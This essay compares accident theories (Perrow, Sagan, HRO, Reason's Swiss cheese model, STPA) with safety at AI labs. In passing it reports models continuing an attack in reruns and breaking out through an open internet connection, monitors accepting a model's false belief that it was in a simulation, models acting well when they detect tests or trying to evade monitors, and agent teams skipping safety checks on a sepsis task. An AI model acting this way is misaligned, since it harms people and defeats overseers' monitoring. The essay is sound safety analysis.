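- Deference to expertise means letting the people who know most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Thiokol's executives did the opposite when they voted on Challenger without their engineers.

The US nuclear industry learned some of this from the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says it led to sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment to suit the people who use it.

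### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of American nuclear weapons history for near misses, and he found many. This history should have favored HRO theory, because the military had money, discipline and constant training, everyone knew how terrible an accident would be, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

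During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on the fence and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them before takeoff.

Another safeguard created a new danger in 1968, when a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the radar station so that commanders could tell a communications failure from a Soviet attack. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed the station and looked like a Soviet attack, causing the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to prevent.

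Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He added that organizations fail to learn from near misses partly because the groups inside them have their own interests to protect.

However, every near miss is also a recovery. The officer did stop the planes at Volk Field, and the bombs at Thule did not produce a nuclear explosion. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that readers can take Sagan's cases as proof that the country was lucky or that its defenses worked well. To decide, we would have to know how often the same situations would have ended badly, and we can't repeat the events to find out.

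AI labs can rerun parts of an incident. Anthropic restarted its research model from points partway through its attack, and in most of the new runs the model continued the attack. The model's original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck. I think being able to rerun incidents gives labs an advantage over the organizations Sagan studied, provided that they do this for their near misses and publish the results.

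### What both theories leave out

Leveson and colleagues object to Perrow's rating of whole industries. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, and mining and most manufacturing among the least. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mines and some factories have poor safety records. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred how complex and coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make the theory circular.

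They argue that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. But if air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers are loosely coupled, their success does not show that good habits can overcome tight coupling, which weakens the case for high-reliability organizations (HROs). A sailor can safely call off a landing on a carrier because the sky around it is usually empty, whereas a pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another plane.

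Accidents can also happen without a failed part, though both theories tend to assume otherwise. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its legs vibrated normally as they unfolded. The software treated the vibration as a landing and shut off the engines. Every part, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable parts or extra copies of them would not have saved the spacecraft.

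On this view, the risk at an AI lab depends heavily on the lab's own choices, such as whether test machines have any route to the internet, whether someone must approve a model's actions before they take effect, and how long the lab waits before using a new model to help build the next one.

### Could an AI lab become an HRO?

Hendrycks has doubts about applying the theory of high-reliability organizations (HROs) to AI. In his textbook he notes that HROs know their technology almost completely, change it slowly and treat safety as part of their mission. Leveson and colleagues make the same points against applying HRO theory to most other industries.

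AI labs clearly lack the knowledge. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehavior that severe. Labs also change their technology very quickly, whereas air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practices, faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

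The evidence on mission is more mixed. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without losing much, and Anthropic did something similar when it paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But a lab racing its competitors is more like a carrier at war, which has other priorities. The space shuttle is an even closer comparison. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for a vehicle with just over 4,000 critical components, because an organization working at the edge of its knowledge cannot resolve every problem before it acts.

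I don't think a lab can become a high-reliability organization (HRO) as a whole while it keeps training models it does not understand, because predicting what a new model will do is not a well-understood engineering problem. It could still run parts of its work that way. Engineers understand fairly well how to keep test machines off the internet, guard a model's weights and control who may switch off a safeguard, and the Claude break-ins came from a failure in one of these areas.

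### When everyone is responsible

HRO researchers valued having several people check the same thing, and they admired organizations in which anyone who sees a problem is responsible for it until someone fixes it. In a 2004 paper, Sagan argued that this could backfire through "social shirking", in which people check less carefully because they expect others to check too.

Something similar happens among AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and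 savings. Each team had a manager and eight coders, each of whom wrote one piece of the software.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two less capable ones. Teams less often tested the finished program, noticed the harm, or tried to fix it once they had noticed. These three behaviors, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility, statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

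This is a strong effect, because extra members should make checking more likely. If a single agent tests the finished program 90 percent of the time, nine agents deciding independently would each need to test it only 23 percent of the time to match that rate, since 1 − 0.77⁹ is about 0.9. For a team to test less often than one agent, its members must be much less likely to test than an agent working alone.

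Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. Naming a lead worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety document for the whole team. The comparison with Sagan is mine; Srinivasan and colleagues draw on bystander experiments and Vaughan's study of Challenger. But their result fits Sagan's warning better than it fits the HRO ideal of shared ownership.

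The researchers tested only Claude models, and the pattern varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview shrank to 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain how the models behaved in Anthropic's break-ins, because each involved a single model working alone. It may help explain why neither of the two companies that could have checked the open connection noticed it.

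## Which safety methods carry over to AI, and where does the likeness fail?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI labs to borrow safety methods from industries that have had longer to learn about accidents. These methods include a strong safety culture, layered safeguards, and a newer kind of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. Each rests on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

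### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from the investigation of Chernobyl, and investigators took years to settle what had caused that accident.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water carried heat away and also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the state of the fuel, the position of the control rods and the power level that night made this effect strong enough to outweigh all other influences on the reactor's power.

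The Chernobyl crew wanted to find out how long the turbines would keep spinning and powering the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. In a test a year earlier, the power had run down too fast, so the plant was now testing new voltage regulators. After a long delay, the reactor's power dropped far below the level planned for the test. The crew pulled out most of the control rods to bring it partway back up, then went ahead with the test.

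Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in should shut a reactor down. But each RBMK rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the power there rose before the absorbing part arrived. When the Chernobyl crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, nearly all the rods started down together, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Staff at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had noticed the effect in 1983. The designers told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did.

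The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on the Soviet delegation's account for its first report on Chernobyl, in September 1986. According to NEI Magazine, the delegation admitted weaknesses in the design but blamed flagrant violations by the operators. INSAG revised its explanation in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which put much more weight on the reactor's design and on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule.

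INSAG did not clear the operators, who had run the reactor with fewer rods in the core than the rules required. The IAEA's summary of the revised report says INSAG stood by its general conclusions of 1986. Kroll and colleagues therefore overstate the findings when they write that investigators found no operator deviation from procedure.

The 1986 report introduced the term "safety culture" but did not make its meaning clear, as the IAEA acknowledged when it published INSAG's fuller treatment in 1991. INSAG then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that give nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The psychologist James Reason complained in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that this definition describes an ideal but not how to reach it.

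Reason thought managers could build a safety culture out of ordinary practices, above all a system for reporting mistakes. People report more when they are safe from punishment as far as practicable, the scheme hides their names, and the office that collects reports cannot discipline anyone. It also helps if reporting is easy and gets a quick, useful response. Pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA's aviation scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the scheme received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. At British Airways, reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the most serious categories fell by two-thirds in two years. That fall is encouraging because more reporting should by itself have turned up more serious incidents.

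#### What AI lab staff can say

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". One departing employee's opinion is limited evidence, especially about the company today. But reporters revealed the same month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. In Hendrycks and his co-authors' story about a fictional AI company, a similar agreement keeps the risk officer silent after he resigns.

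California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules protect staff who make an alarming discovery, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and the danger must be "specific and substantial". Aviation's schemes collect reports of thousands of small mistakes that would never meet that standard.

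Kroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can install a culture, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system. A culture can make it acceptable to object to a launch, but whether the objection stops the launch depends on who has authority and what the organization rewards. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, because in experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had limited effect when teammates saw the role as a formality.

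One safety method that may carry over to AI is for leaders to commit to limits in advance. Google's reliability engineers agree with managers on how much failure a service may have, and if it exceeds that amount, it becomes acceptable to delay new features. Executives can override the limit, but this is deliberately difficult. An AI lab could likewise decide before testing a model which results would block its release. But Google has a commercial reason to keep its services running, and a lab may have less reason to honor a limit that mainly protects outsiders.

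Reason and Kroll and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, since Reason also thought that practices were much easier to change than values. A harder problem for AI is that INSAG's definition assumes people can judge how significant a safety issue is. A pilot knows that a near collision is serious, but researchers who catch a model lying in a test may honestly disagree about whether it is a quirk or an early sign of something dangerous. A good reporting system will not resolve that disagreement.

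### Layers with holes

Reason also devised the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model illustrates defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through.

Hendrycks's textbook gives an example with three layers of protection. Training teaches a model to refuse 90 percent of harmful requests. An "artificial conscience" stops it from harming people in pursuit of its objective, but fails 10 percent of the time. Other AI systems watch the model and catch 90 percent of harmful actions.

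If all three layers guarded against the same danger and failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The chance is much higher if the layers share a weakness. When a single weakness or event defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose each of the three layers fails 10 percent of the time, and a common cause defeats all three at once 5 percent of the time. Each layer must then fail about 5.3 percent of the time when the common cause is absent, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 1 in 20. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 in 1,000, about fifty times lower. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each fails 10 percent of the time whether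 or not the failures are independent. Even a common cause that occurred only one time in 1,000 would roughly double the risk compared with independent failures.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a failure like this on an airliner. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Fans and valves should have carried the smoke away, but the battery failure also cut power to the valves.

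In an AI lab, a single cause can weaken several safeguards at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a lab whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code. The lab's policies determine what the agent may do, how carefully people review its code, and what sets off an alarm. If the lab is in a hurry, or its staff are tired of false alarms, it may loosen all of these together. Each change can look reasonable to the person making it. A safeguard can also share a weakness with the model it monitors, as when Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

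Multiplying the textbook's figures also assumes that every layer guards against the same danger. The first layer, refusal training, stops people from misusing the model, while the conscience stops the model from doing harm in pursuit of its own objective. A model acting on its own never has to get past the refusal training, so only two layers count against that danger, and the figure is 1 in 100 if they fail independently. Different layers do prevent a wider range of risks, which Hendrycks treats as a strength, but three layers spread over two dangers give less protection against either one than three layers devoted to it.

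The textbook is inconsistent about the model as a whole. Chapter 1 recommends it for AI, but Chapter 4 explains it at length and then reports that safety engineers largely consider it and similar approaches "overly simplistic and outdated". One reason is that it focuses on failed parts, so it does not account for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Kroll and colleagues add that it treats failures as random.

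Of the Swiss cheese model's assumptions, AI is most likely to break the one that safeguards fail at random, because a capable AI can search for a way through. If the safeguards together let through 1 in 1,000 attempts, an AI that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The Swiss cheese model is still a useful reminder to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons, but a lab should not use it to calculate risk.

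### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an agency, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. An accident can happen because the feedback is missing or wrong.

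Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a flight simulator in Austria whose pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots kept pressing the brakes. The best solution was to fix the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides it into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next, they look for unsafe control actions. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could occur.

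Consider a committee that decides whether to release an AI model. The loss to prevent is an attack that kills many people, and the hazard is that the public has access to a model whose abilities exceed its safeguards. The committee can approve, restrict or withdraw the model. Its feedback comes from tests before release and from reports of misuse afterward. STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe control action:

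| Kind of unsafe action | Example | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails to act | The committee leaves the model available after users learn to defeat its safeguards | Reports of misuse go to customer support, which does not pass them on |
| The controller acts when it should not | The committee approves a model that can help build weapons | The testers examined an earlier, weaker version |
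| The controller acts too early or too late | The committee withdraws the model after attackers have used it | Company rules require a meeting of executives first |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The committee ends a trial with selected users after a week | A competitor announces a launch |

Every entry in the last column can occur without a broken part or a careless person. Each also suggests a rule the lab could adopt, such as testing the exact version it will release, or naming someone who can withdraw a model without a meeting. A more serious problem arises if the lab publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then keep a copy and the committee cannot withdraw the model. Any safeguard that depends on withdrawal no longer works.

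#### What the method finds at AI labs

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to their imagined lab, which they reconstructed from laws and from documents published by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The documents specify who can widen the use of a model before an audit, but not who can narrow it. They also leave unclear who has the authority to pause a model and who must report incidents. The researchers acknowledge that someone inside the companies may well hold these powers, but an outsider can't check.

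The analysis also found that a correct decision could come too late. A lab may order a shutdown only after the agent has done damage, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed approval. Labs often monitor agents only after a session ends, so a reviewer may accept code before a warning about it arrives. That reviewer has usually read the agent's own explanation of the code, which makes it harder to judge the code independently.

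These are useful questions for a lab to answer, but they don't show that any lab has these faults. The researchers worked from descriptions of how labs are supposed to operate, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and did not rank the hazards. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) had earlier tested the approach on a very simple control system.

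Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, and finding more scenarios does not prove that it prevents more accidents. Kroll and colleagues, who favor STAMP, warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

STPA suits AI better than the Swiss cheese model does, because it needs no failure rates and does not treat failures as random. But to use it, analysts must be able to describe the system and its purpose. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety makes sense only for a system in a particular use, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That seems too strong, since a lab can at least analyze its own use of a model, though it can't list every way that millions of other people will use it.

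STPA also depends on reliable feedback. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the release committee will receive reassuring results and may approve a dangerous model. An analyst can record this as a scenario, but the method cannot make the test results trustworthy.

### Where the likeness fails

A reactor can surprise its operators, but it does not try to deceive them or get around their safeguards. Nuclear plants do plan for human saboteurs, so the older industries have some experience with intelligent opponents, but not with the technology itself being the opponent. Carlucci and colleagues note that one of their methods assumes everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions, an assumption that would fail for a model trying to evade its monitors.

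Another difference is that a model is easy to copy. The explosion at Chernobyl destroyed one reactor, but a thief who steals a model's weights can run it anywhere, and every copy has the same flaws. Copying has advantages too, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can send a fix to every user at once. A model is also physically easier to stop than a reactor. The core at Three Mile Island kept producing heat after shutdown, whereas a model does nothing once its computers stop, unless a copy is running elsewhere.

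The theory is missing, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and so are useful statistics on AI's worst failures. Carlucci and colleagues note that a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no record for estimating how often one might. They also found no accepted way to break such an event into steps and assign a probability to each.

Defenders of the analogy can argue that these differences strengthen the warning Hendrycks and his co-authors draw from reactors. That is a good argument about how likely accidents are, but a weaker one about how bad they will be, because engineers can use physics to calculate what a damaged reactor can release, while the worst outcome of an AI accident is still in dispute. The differences also make the remedies less effective. A lab that cannot tell which anomalies matter will get less from a reporting system than an airline does, and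 layers of defense designed for random failures may not stop an intelligent opponent.

Hendrycks recognizes part of this problem. He warns in his textbook that comparing AI with rockets or power plants can mislead, and that "we should not anchor to individual safety approaches" from those industries. He recommends studying how people, organizations and technology interact in hazardous systems generally. That advice is compatible with using the disasters as a warning, but it fits poorly with the confident recommendation of the Swiss cheese model in chapter 1.

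Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same disasters. They argue that AI developers put too much faith in improving and testing models, because a system can fail even when every part works. They also reject the focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, because it draws attention from harm AI already does. One of their examples is a program hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated need from past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, it underestimated how sick they were. Hendrycks's textbook uses the same case to show how an AI system can pursue a measurable goal that differs from the one people intended, which he thinks could become catastrophic in more powerful systems.

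The first criticism is persuasive, because Anthropic could not have learned from a model's test scores that its test machines were connected to the internet. The second criticism does not follow from the history. Safety engineers look for hazards before anyone gets hurt, and in 1983 the danger from the RBMK's control rods was still hypothetical.
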